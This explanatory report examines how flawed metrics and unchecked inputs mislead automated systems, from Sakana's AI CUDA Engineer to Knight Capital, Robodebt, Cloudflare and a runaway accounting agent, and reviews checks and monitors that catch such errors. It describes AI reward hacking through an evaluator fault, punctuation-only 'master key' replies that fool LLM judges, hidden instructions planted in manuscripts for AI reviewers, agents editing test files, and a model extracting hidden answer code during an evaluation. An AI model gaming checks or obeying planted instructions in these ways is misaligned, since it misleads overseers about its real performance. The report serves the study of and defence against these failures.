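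Accuracy hid Pythia's collapse into detecting nothing but didn't drive it, because the system worked towards targets for sensitivity and specificity and used F1 to compare prompts. According to the paper, overcorrection drove the collapse. A prompt tightened to avoid false alarms missed real cases, and the next revision swung too far the other way. The research group's own summary, Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), suggests that the system learned to detect nothing while chasing better scores, but the paper's design doesn't support a simple version of that account.

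Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. An agent that redirected the tuning whenever it stalled produced the best brain-fog prompt on the first set of notes, with an F1 of 0.47, but that prompt scored 0 on the second set. A selector that waited for all seven rounds and chose the prompt with the best F1 on the first set avoided this collapse, but it chose round 1 for all three symptoms, so the six later rounds didn't improve its results. For brain fog, round 2 would have scored 0.44 instead of 0.25, but a handful of cases wasn't enough to show that.

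The paper also reports that the selected brain-fog prompt beat an expert word list by 331%, but that list flagged every note, so it was a very weak baseline. The results only partly support the claim that rarer symptoms suffer more, because shortness of breath, the most common symptom, lost more of its F1 than chest pain did. The study is good evidence that high accuracy can conceal a useless detector. Its evidence about how often self-tuning produces one is weaker, because it covers one hospital and, for the basic system, one sequence of seven rounds per symptom.

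Choosing among saved versions can work when the data used to choose are informative enough. In *SAGE* (2026), one prompt-tuning method got worse on validation tasks in later rounds while it kept improving on its training tasks. The method's prompt with the best validation score still had the highest test accuracy.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

A fault in the evaluator can favour the same candidates in every test, whereas luck varies between tests. A search that tries enough candidates will probably find some that benefit from the fault and rank them highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an artificial example in which a predictive model is accurate on past data, but the option with the best prediction achieves nothing in practice because the model had little data near that option. Splitting the data into separate samples protects against luck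 but doesn't help here.

One real case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The system writes CUDA kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's graphics processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system searched for faster kernels for 250 operations from the KernelBench benchmark. Language models proposed four kernels at a time. An evaluator compared each kernel's output with that of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and timed the kernel. The system then gave the models up to five of the correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and prompted them for better ones.

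Sakana reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's own for 186 of the operations. The median speedup among those was 1.52 times, and for some operations it was 50 times or more. But some of the kernels had never passed a real correctness test, because the system had found a memory fault in the evaluation code that let it avoid the test. A search that selects for speed will keep such kernels, since a kernel that doesn't have to produce the right answer can be very fast.

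According to Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, a Twitter user outside the company noticed the exploit while examining some of Sakana's kernels. Lange and colleagues credit the user, @main_horse, in their report. They also describe checking their top kernels for accuracy and for exploitative code, but they missed this fault.

*KernelBench v0.1*, from the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a trick of this kind. The generated kernel does nothing, and the evaluator reads its "output" from reused memory, which may already hold a correct result. The nightly job that read yesterday's 81.2 from a leftover variable failed in the same way, though nobody there was searching for a trick.

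Sakana now acknowledges in its report that the AI CUDA Engineer found a way to cheat "in a small percentage of cases", and says it strengthened the evaluator. An update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company as saying this happened in "a number of cases". By then outside analysts had failed to confirm the claimed speedups, and the company admitted that the system might still be cheating.

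A small percentage of faulty results matters when a search ranks by the score that the fault inflates. Sakana's archive lists 17,481 kernels as correct. If 0.5% of them had bypassed the check, those roughly 87 kernels could fill most of the top places for speed. The company had also released the archive as verified kernels that others could use to train models, so the error could have spread to systems that never ran the faulty evaluator.

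A later paper from Sakana, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), introduces a replacement benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions. It gives examples of kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. The original announcement had presented some gains of about that size as successes. Those gains weren't necessarily fake, but speedups so far above the median should have prompted someone to read the code.

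Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes it as improving an easy-to-measure proxy without improving the true objective, or while making it worse. It can happen without any intent to deceive. A random mistake that bypassed the check would have survived Sakana's selection just as well as a deliberate exploit.

### Answers and documents written to fool a judge

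People outside the team may also want a higher score. Someone who enters a model on a leaderboard, submits a paper or publishes a web page can adapt the work to the judge instead of improving it. Rewriting documents in Wikipedia's style was enough to raise their scores in quality filters, so the manipulation needn't involve false content.

Language-model judges can accept answers that contain almost nothing. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten such replies, called "master keys", on several judges and sets of questions. GPT-4o marked punctuation-only replies as correct up to 35% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 were also vulnerable. Judges that the researchers retrained to resist these replies accepted almost none.

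Correcting for the judge's error rates does not protect against deliberate manipulation. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and accepts 10% of ordinary wrong answers, and a model answers 60% of questions correctly. The judge will pass 61% of the model's answers, and the correction will recover the true 60%. If the model instead replaces every answer it would get wrong with an empty reply that the judge accepts 35% of the time, the observed rate rises to 71% and the corrected rate to about 72%. The correction fails because it relies on an error rate measured on ordinary wrong answers, and a manipulator can choose the kinds of wrong answers that the judge handles worst.

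An optimising program can find the same weakness unaided. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks, describes a model that found these replies while being trained with a judge's verdicts as its reward. It ended up producing little more than the opening words of a solution, because those were enough to earn the reward. The survey also covers attacks that a person must start, such as inserting symbols into words so that a judge no longer recognises harmful content, or using a program to search for text that will steer the judge's decision.

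Some researchers have tried to manipulate automated reviewers of scientific papers by hiding instructions in their manuscripts that ask for a favourable review. A person looking at the page wouldn't notice the instructions, but a language model given the file's extracted text receives them along with the paper and may follow them. Someone who checks the review against the visible pages may then find nothing that explains it.

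### Telling luck from a loophole

Scoring the winner again on new questions can help identify why its score was high. If luck raised the score, the new score will on average fall to the winner's true level. If the winner bypasses the check, as Sakana's kernels did, its score may stay just as high however many new questions are used.

| Cause of the high score | Likely result with new questions and the same evaluator | What has to change |
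|---|---|---|
| Chance | The score falls towards its true level | More test data, or data that played no part in the selection |
| The optimising program exploits a fault | The score stays high if the fault affects the new questions too | The evaluator, followed by a new test of everything it approved |
| An outsider manipulates the judge | The score stays high for as long as the outsider can tailor the work | The judge and the material that outsiders can put before it, with repeated tests as methods change |

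Programs that have memorised the answers to particular tests are a partial exception, because new questions can expose them. In *EvilGenie* (2025), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld built programming tasks in which agents could easily cheat, for instance by writing the expected answers into the code or editing the test files. An LLM judge was highly effective at recognising clear cases of cheating, and additional hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

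That result concerns agents trying to pass tests, not people trying to fool the judge that looks for cheating. The same caution applies to results from retrained judges. They rejected the empty replies that researchers already knew about, but an outsider whose method stops working can look for another.

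## Documented cases in which an unchecked input caused a large failure

Software can do great damage by acting on a bad input, even if nobody has manipulated that input. In each of the five cases in this section, a program acted on an input that was wrong, incomplete or unsuitable for the decision, and nothing stopped it in time. Only some of the inputs were strictly metrics. The others were a setting in a stock order, a generated file and an entry in a ledger, but software relied on them in the same way.

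### Knight Capital, 2012: one server out of eight

Knight Capital Americas, a broker, accounted for about 10% of all trading in shares listed in the United States. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes of unintended trades. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out the causes in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

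Knight's order router, SMARS, filled customers' "parent" orders by sending smaller "child" orders to exchanges. An order could carry a flag, a yes-or-no setting that turned on a particular function. One flag used to turn on Power Peg, a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2012 Knight reused that flag for a new function connected with a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight didn't require a second person to check.

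As a result, a well-formed "yes" had a different meaning on the eighth server than on the other seven. Power Peg should have stopped once it had filled a parent order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the filled shares, and nobody retested Power Peg afterwards. When the market opened, the eighth server sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it didn't send this information to the router.

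The 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order. Knight bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. Its trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

Knight's own system emailed staff about the problem well before the loss. Starting at 8:01 that morning, ahead of the 9:30 market open, it sent 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

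After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Knight's unwanted positions eventually grew to more than 3,000 times that limit. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm. The screen also lagged and showed inaccurate figures under the heavy volume.

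Knight's engineers then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. This is normally a sensible response to a bad release, but Knight was still receiving orders with the flag, which now activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation or a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the disaster. It also criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight agreed to pay $12 million and to hire an independent consultant to review its systems. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on market access.

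Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in a related failure ten months earlier. After a weekend exercise in October 2011, one trading desk was still using the test data on Monday morning to generate real price quotes. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. It didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, and it had no way to test whether they were using stale data.

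### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: one sensor out of two

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A flight-control program called MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor's reading was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. After the pilots corrected this, MCAS could push the nose down again while the reading stayed high.

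On 29 October 2018 one of these aircraft, Lion Air Flight 610, crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its final report (2019) that the sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The second sensor was working, but MCAS did not compare the two. On 10 March 2019 a false reading from a single sensor activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and another 157 people died.

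The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight. That crew regained control by switching off the motor that moved the tail, but their written report left out important symptoms, and the aircraft went back into service. Boeing had also intended every 737 MAX to have a warning for when the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air hadn't bought.

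The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned MCAS. The program now compares the two sensors and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always overpower it.

Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. Boeing's repair works despite this because MCAS can be disabled whenever the sensors disagree, and pilots can fly the aircraft safely without it. The comparison gives no protection if both sensors are wrong by a similar amount.

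### Robodebt, 2015 to 2019: an annual income divided by 26

In Australia, people on benefits such as unemployment payments report their earnings every two weeks, and their payment depends on what they earned in that period. The government's Robodebt scheme compared these reports with the tax office's annual income records. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no other evidence, the scheme could spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculate a debt from the result.

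Suppose someone earns $26,000 in six months, then loses the job and receives benefits for the other six, truthfully reporting no income. Dividing $26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights gives $1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which the person earned nothing. The scheme would count that $1,000 a fortnight as undeclared income and demand money back.

The annual figure in this example is correct, so checking it against the tax office's records would find no error. The mistake is using it as evidence about a particular fortnight. Officials had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, for instance by obtaining pay records from an employer. The scheme cut back that work and left people to prove they didn't owe the money.

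A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that the scheme gave inaccurate results and didn't follow the law on calculating income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) by APRA, the country's financial regulator. In the report's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

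By late 2016, the Robodebt scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the law journal LSJ. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme noted that it was under heavy public criticism by then, but the government kept it going until November 2019. *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, in the trade publication Mortgage Business, reports that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each.

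In November 2019 the Australian government stopped raising debts based only on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging. The debts had already caused distress. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted the inquiry's conclusion that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

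Robodebt suggests that keeping people in charge is not enough to stop a faulty metric. People chose the method, heard the objections and could have halted it at any time.

### Cloudflare, 2025: a file with too many rows

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. Part of its service is a machine-learning model that gives each request a bot score, an estimate of whether a person or a program sent it, and website owners can use the score to block requests. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits it takes into account. A database query generates a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in its network. The company says it updates the file this quickly because attackers change their tactics quickly.

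On 18 November 2025 the file brought down much of the network. According to the post-mortem that Cloudflare (2025) published that day, engineers had changed the database's access permissions at 11:05. The query requested a table's columns without specifying a database, so it returned duplicate rows once the account could see a second database containing the same table. It still ran without an error, and the file it produced was in the usual format.

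The software that read the file reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the roughly 60 in use. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed because it had no provision for handling that error. (The post-mortem describes the file as having doubled in size, but going from about 60 features to more than 200 would take more than a tripling. It doesn't explain the difference.)

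Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software, and the same file made them fail in different ways. The newer version crashed and returned error pages to visitors. The older version kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away many real people, with no error to tell them that the score was meaningless.

An automated test detected trouble at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors, but finding the cause took about two more hours. The engineers had been changing the permissions gradually, so at first only part of the database returned duplicates. Every five minutes the network might receive a good file or a bad one, so it repeatedly recovered and failed. Engineers suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened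 to go down at the same time.

By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was responsible. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and restored an earlier one. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and the remaining services recovered by 17:06.

Cloudflare said it would check files generated by its own systems as strictly as files from customers, add more switches for turning off features across the whole network, and review how its traffic software handles errors. These were still plans when Cloudflare wrote the post-mortem, so the post-mortem contains no evidence of how well they work. *Internet report Cloudflare outage November 18 2025*, by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, mentions another Cloudflare outage, on 5 December.

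Cloudflare sent its file everywhere at once, as CrowdStrike had done with its faulty update. A trial on a few machines would probably have exposed the crash within minutes, but it might not have exposed the false zeros unless someone had been watching the distribution of scores.

### The accounting agent, 2026: a loop of paid calls

Only one of the five cases involves an AI agent, and it is the least well documented. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Help Net Security, 2026) takes it from a case study in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security company, Mandiant. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to outside services in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the loop disrupted business transactions that were in progress.

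*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives more detail, which it also attributes to the Mandiant report. In this account, the agent was checking the ledger of an unnamed financial company for discrepancies when it found a corrupted null value, a field that should have held data but didn't. The tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent then repeatedly tried to correct the record. It had permission to change the company's billing databases as well as read them, which would explain how it disrupted transactions.

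Churchill is the only source for the null value and the failed tool, which Help Net Security doesn't mention. He writes for a company that runs its own fleet of agents, and part of his article describes that company's safeguards. The loop, the number of calls and the cost have better support, but they also come from a single investigation of a company that Mandiant didn't name.

The figures work out to more than four calls a second, at about $3.30 per call. Churchill argues that a spending report would have come too late and that the agent needed to check a limit before each call. If it had stopped after 200 calls, the bill would have been about $670. Neither account describes an earlier warning, who stopped the agent or what the company changed afterwards.

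### Speed, scale and the chance to undo the harm

| Case | How long it lasted | Scale | What the software relied on | What could be undone | First sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | More than 4 million trades, $460 million lost | One flag with two meanings | Knight could close its positions, but at a loss | Automated emails before the market opened |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Minutes on each flight | 346 deaths | One of two sensors | Nothing | Trouble on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight |
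| Robodebt | More than four years | More than 400,000 people, $1.73 billion in debts | Annual income | The debts, but not the distress | Not established here; heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 |
| Cloudflare | About three hours for most traffic | Most of the company's core traffic | One generated file | The file and the service, but not the lost time | An automated test, after three minutes |
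| Accounting agent | Less than an hour | More than 15,000 calls, about $50,000 | One ledger entry, according to Churchill | Not reported | Not reported |

The speed of a failure affected how much a person could do to limit it. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading, so even a quick human response would have left a large loss. But Robodebt, the slowest of the five cases, lasted longest. Its managers let the scheme continue for almost three years after the first heavy criticism, until averaging ended.

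In all four of the better-documented cases, some warning came before the worst of the harm was over. Knight received its warning an hour and a half before the market opened, and Lion Air received one on the flight before the crash. Cloudflare's test detected a problem almost immediately but didn't identify what was wrong. Connecting the warnings to something that could stop the software would therefore have helped more than earlier detection alone. These cases can't show how often people ignore warnings, though, because a warning that someone acts on rarely leads to a public inquiry.

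A second source of information existed in those four cases. Knight's system had recorded that the orders had been filled, the 737 MAX had another sensor, Australian employers had pay records, and Cloudflare had earlier files with about 60 features. The pay records would have taken much effort to obtain, but in the other three cases checking the input against the second source would have been easy, and nobody had built that check into the decision.

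Reverting to an earlier state worked for Cloudflare but not for Knight. Cloudflare replaced the faulty input with one that had worked that morning. Knight restored old code while the new input kept arriving, and the old code interpreted it differently. A team that plans to recover by reverting a change therefore has to know that the earlier version still works with the data it will receive.

### What applies to language-model agents

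Of these systems, only the accounting agent chose its own next step. Knight's router, MCAS and Robodebt followed fixed rules. Cloudflare's bot score came from a learned model, but the outage was caused by ordinary code, which produced the bad file and crashed on reading it.

The four cases without an agent still matter for agents because much of the damage came from what the software was allowed to do. A more capable program than MCAS, with the same single sensor and control over the tail, would have had little basis for rejecting a false but plausible reading. Given both sensors, it might have noticed that they disagreed. Likewise, an agent that received only annual incomes could not have worked out what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight.

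The cases are a poor guide to how often agents would fail, because an agent's behaviour can vary between runs, whereas fixed software usually does the same thing given the same input and state. One flagged test order sent to Knight's eighth server would have exposed the fault, but an agent might handle a null value correctly in ten tests and start a loop in the eleventh.

Agents might do better than fixed software, or even people, when a warning is explicit. In Kraishan's experiment, they reacted to error messages far more often than to silently altered values. An agent assigned to read Knight's 97 emails might well have reported the problem. It would have had more trouble with a bot score of zero or an averaged income, which came with no error message. Nobody has tested agents on these incidents, so this is an inference from simpler tasks.

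Unlike a fixed script, an agent can also respond to a failure by trying one correction after another, and each attempt may cost money or change data. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, agents that kept retrying a failing call made up fewer answers, but the extra attempts did no harm in that setting. When an agent uses paid services and can edit a company's billing records, the same persistence can cost more than the original error.

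## Checks on the number before anything acts on it

In most of those failures, information that could have exposed the error already existed, but nothing compared the number with it. A check compares the number with an expected format, an earlier number, a known answer, a second calculation or a person's judgement before the software acts. Each of these comparisons catches only some errors, so a team usually needs several.

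### Format, range, freshness and completeness

A schema check tests whether data have the expected fields and types, and a range check tests whether values lie within set limits. Both take a few lines of code and almost no computing time. A limit on sudden growth would have stopped Cloudflare's oversized file. Neither check can catch a wrong value that has the expected type and lies within the limits, and limits that are too tight reject unusual but correct data.

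A freshness check compares the time or run number attached to a value with that of the current run, so it can reject a value left over from an earlier run. It can also reveal that a monitor has stopped. In the personal assistant that Wu studied, a monitoring program failed and stayed down for seven days because nothing checked whether it was running. The program now updates a small file at regular intervals, and a separate job checks the file's age. A fresh value can still be wrong, since a broken sensor can produce a new wrong reading every second.

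A completeness check compares the number of items received with the number expected. The expected number has to come from outside the data, because a table missing half its rows looks like a complete, shorter table. An empty result is harder to interpret because it can mean either that nothing exists or that the program couldn't check. Wu's diagnostic tools returned nothing for weeks because they lacked permission, so the operators made them record permission denials separately from empty results.

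### Checking an agent's operations on data

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a program that sits between a data-analysis agent and its files. The agent states each operation in a structured form that names its inputs. Before running the operation, RADAR compares it with what it has recorded about those inputs.

In one task, the agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. One system merged the two tables without a rule for matching rows, so the query paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other and returned 25 rows without an error. RADAR rejected a merge of this kind, and its agent then paired the entries by rank.

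RADAR rejects a filter value only if it has a complete list of the values in that column. If the list contains just "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States" and returns the two valid names. If it has only a preview of the column, it lets the filter through, because the value might appear further down. A similar check could have caught the request for "vice_president" that returned zero results from a commercial data service, if the agent had the vendor's full list of job levels.

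Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly verifies its own plans, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. Both used the same language model. Silent errors, which the researchers counted only among answers that scored zero, fell from 405 to 289. Tasks without an answer fell from 84 to 24.

The checks account for only part of the improvement, because RADAR also has a better way of finding relevant data. With its checks, feedback and automatic repairs switched off, it made 377 silent errors. Together, these features cut that number by 88, or 23%, but more than a quarter of the tasks still ended in a silent error.

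Most of the remaining errors can't be detected from the data. Faulty transformations, such as bad merges, fell from 12.4% of delivered answers with DS-STAR to 3.7% with RADAR, but errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. For example, an agent that uses last year's figures to answer a question about this year may not break any rule about columns or merges.

Even with its checks, RADAR cost less and ran faster than DS-STAR on the 104 tasks of the KramaBench benchmark. RADAR cost $1.16 in total and took 89 seconds per task, while DS-STAR cost $3.47 and took 307 seconds. The two systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to show how much money or time the checks add.

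### Drift tests

A drift test compares current data or scores with earlier ones and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. It can expose a sudden fault that nobody set a fixed limit to catch. If it also compares inputs, it can show, for example, that customers who used to write in English now write in Spanish, so an error rate measured earlier may no longer apply. But a drift test can't distinguish a fault from a real improvement, and it misses errors that were there from the start. It should include a comparison with a fixed reference so that small declines don't add up unnoticed.

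The main drawback of these checks is false alarms, and avoiding them requires knowing how much the system varies when nothing is wrong. Kraishan ran the same models on the same tasks twice without introducing a fault, and the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, a renamed parameter or a silently altered value, agents reached the same state as a fault-free run in 59% to 60% of cases. Someone who expected 100% agreement would have blamed the faults for a loss of about 40 percentage points. Compared with the 63.3% baseline, only removing a tool clearly did harm, lowering the rate to 39.9%.

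### Known-answer tests and independent recomputation

A known-answer test runs the measurement on an input whose correct result is already known. It would have worked well on the faulty code executor that Yang and colleagues gave their agents, because the executor applied the same wrong factor throughout a problem. An agent that used it to compute 2 + 2 would have received something like 4.8 and known that the tool was broken.

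The agent would have learned little from the same test about Yang and colleagues' altered search results, because those alterations affected only the answer to the question at hand. A known-answer test can only detect faults that affect its items, so the items should resemble the real work and include rare cases. They should also include wrong answers that the measurement ought to reject, because otherwise a broken grader that passes everything will pass the test. The extra items take little effort to run, but someone has to establish their answers and keep them out of reach of any model that might memorise them.

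Recomputation means calculating the score again from the raw data with different code. It catches mistakes in the first program, such as a wrong denominator, provided that the second program doesn't share its code or its author's misunderstandings. It is safest for another person to write the second program from a written definition of the metric, without seeing the first. Recomputation requires writing a second program and updating both whenever the definition changes, and it doesn't catch wrong or missing inputs.

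### A monitor that checks answers against tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues tested a form of recomputation on the agents in their fault experiments. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watched each run once an error had appeared and could send the agent advice. When the agent submitted its final answer, the monitor checked it in up to four stages:

1. Grounding. Code extracts the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tools' outputs. If none of them appears there, the monitor objects.
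2. Surface. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. Recomputation. For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the result from the rows that the agent retrieved. This happens before the grounding stage can object, because a correct total usually doesn't appear in any single output.
4. Drift. A language model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task. This is unrelated to the statistical drift described above.

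An objection didn't block the answer. The agent could revise it and submit it once more, so a mistaken objection did limited damage.

With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the fourth stage, 54.7% of runs gave correct answers and 13.4% gave fabricated ones. The advice from a stronger model may account for some of the improvement, because the experiment didn't test it separately from the final check. That advice was the main expense. The monitor averaged 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent itself took 11 steps.

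An earlier version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 flags, 46 were on wrong answers and 39 were on correct ones. The model had no independent way to find the right answer, so it judged whether the answer seemed suspicious. This was harder because most of the agents' answers weren't fabricated. Code can check the narrower question of whether a number appears in a tool's output.

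The recomputation stage misinterpreted some tasks that required a further step, such as converting a total, and flagged correct answers as wrong. For Claude Haiku, fabrication fell by 6.9 points, but correct answers fell by 5.7 points.

The monitor helped least with truncated data, the fault that had caused the most fabrication. It reduced the fabrication rate from 38.3% to 32.1%, but without the fourth stage the rate was 40.7%. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never acted because no error triggered it. When it did check an answer, the agent's sum matched the rows it had received, even though half the rows were missing. Checking for the expected number of rows would address this fault more directly than any of the four stages.

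### Second measures and hidden tests

A second measure helps most when its errors have different causes from the first's. If two tests each miss 10% of bad models and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%, but if the same flaw causes all the misses, the second test adds nothing. In the statistics competition, measuring the width of the confidence intervals as well as their coverage would have exposed a useless script with almost no extra work.

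Two measures can disagree without showing which is wrong. The team then needs a third source of evidence or an action that is safe whichever one is wrong. Frequent disagreements also take time to investigate.

A held-out measure uses questions that played no part in building or selecting the model. It catches improvements that exist only on the questions used for that work, as with the self-improving prompts whose scores rose by 12.5 points without any real gain. It becomes less reliable with repeated use, because an agent that tries 100 versions and sees the held-out score of each can select on that score too. Reporting only a pass or a fail slows this down but doesn't prevent it, so the team needs new questions from time to time.

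The agent must also be unable to read the hidden questions. Telling it not to look is weak protection, given that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code containing an expected answer during METR's evaluation. Keeping the questions on a separate machine that the agent has no permission to read is better. But if the same faulty evaluator scores the hidden questions, the winner may exploit the same fault.

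### Measuring an LLM judge's errors

The people who label a calibration set for an LLM judge shouldn't see the judge's verdicts before labeling. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten correct and ten incorrect answers. The team can use the pilot to estimate which kind of answer contributes more uncertainty to the corrected score, then collect more labels of that kind.

A precise corrected rate requires many human labels. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, 200 human labels gave a corrected rate of 77% with an interval about 14 points wide, and 1,000 labels would narrow the interval only to about 9 points. If people instead graded 200 random answers from the new model without using the judge, the interval would be about 12 points wide. The judge saves labour mainly when the team can reuse its error rates for many models.

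To test whether that reuse is safe, Fiedler recommends calculating the judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model and putting a confidence interval around the difference. If the interval excludes zero, that is a reason not to share the calibration, but an interval that includes zero doesn't prove sharing is safe, because a small sample may have missed the difference. In a simulation where the figure was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave a more biased comparison than the raw scores did. The check needs human labels for every model, so sharing saves less labour than it was supposed to.

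A simpler question can also make a judge more consistent. Kaynar and colleagues first asked two models to sort 216 runs into categories of behaviour, such as retry loops and fabrication, and the models agreed on 67% of them. When the models instead compared the final answers with known correct ones, they agreed on 94%. Two models can agree and both be wrong, but a verdict that changes with the model is a poor basis for a gate.

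Calibrating a judge against human graders can't detect mistakes that both make. The Amazon reviewers who accepted an agent's misreading of an unfamiliar measure would also have marked a judge correct for making the same mistake.

### Telling an agent to check

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes less effort than any other remedy. Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. The "Compare" instruction was to compare the tool's result with the model's own knowledge and the limits of the task. The "Verify" instruction was to make one substantively different check if the result conflicted with that knowledge. The "Disclose" instruction was to report any conflict to the user.

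| Instruction | Wrong search answers adopted | Wrong summary claims adopted | Wrong arithmetic adopted | Accuracy with correct search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% |

"Compare" reduced errors more in two of the three tasks, but it led some models to reject correct results. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct search results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. "Verify" did not lower accuracy with correct results on average, but its benefit varied by model. In arithmetic, GPT-5.4 nano's error rate fell from 60.4% to 31.3%, which accounts for about half of the average improvement on that task, while the rates of two other models hardly changed.

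Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. The instruction did not help. The models treated silently altered values as a problem in 60.6% of runs without it and 59.6% with it.

One likely reason is that the instructions asked for different things. Kraishan asked for a general check, which an agent can satisfy by deciding that the number looks fine. For arithmetic, the agent was told to "verify" by deriving the result another way instead of repeating the original code. Many of Yang and colleagues' models could also do the sums unaided, so they had something to compare the result with, while an agent reading a simulated stock price may have nothing to compare it with.

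Kraishan suggests that his agents were also busy carrying out a plan. In the early experiments with a broken calculator, where a short warning did help, the models only had to judge a single output. Kraishan also counted only written objections, so he would have missed any values that the agents corrected without saying so.

Chance could explain the disagreement too. Kraishan planned 96 runs with a silently altered value under each prompt. If those runs were independent, the margin of error for the difference would be about plus or minus 14 points, which is larger than the average 4 to 10 point reduction in errors from the "verify" instruction. His result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit of that size, and he warns against judging prompting in general from one prompt tested on two related models.

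Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value and to report missing data. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, mostly where the tool had returned an explicit error. With truncated data it went from 38% to 40%, since an agent can't report missing rows it doesn't know about. Instructions are worth including because they are easy to add, but a gate shouldn't depend on them. Even when told to "verify", agents adopted 30% of the wrong sums and 70% of the wrong search answers.

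Changing the models themselves did no better. Yang and colleagues trained three models on examples of resisting bad search results. The best reduction was 4.7 points, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points when the results were correct. They also tried steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations as it writes. A mild adjustment cut Qwen3-30B's adoption of wrong sums from 58% to 45% without reducing its accuracy when the tool worked. The strongest adjustment cut that accuracy from 100% to 10%.

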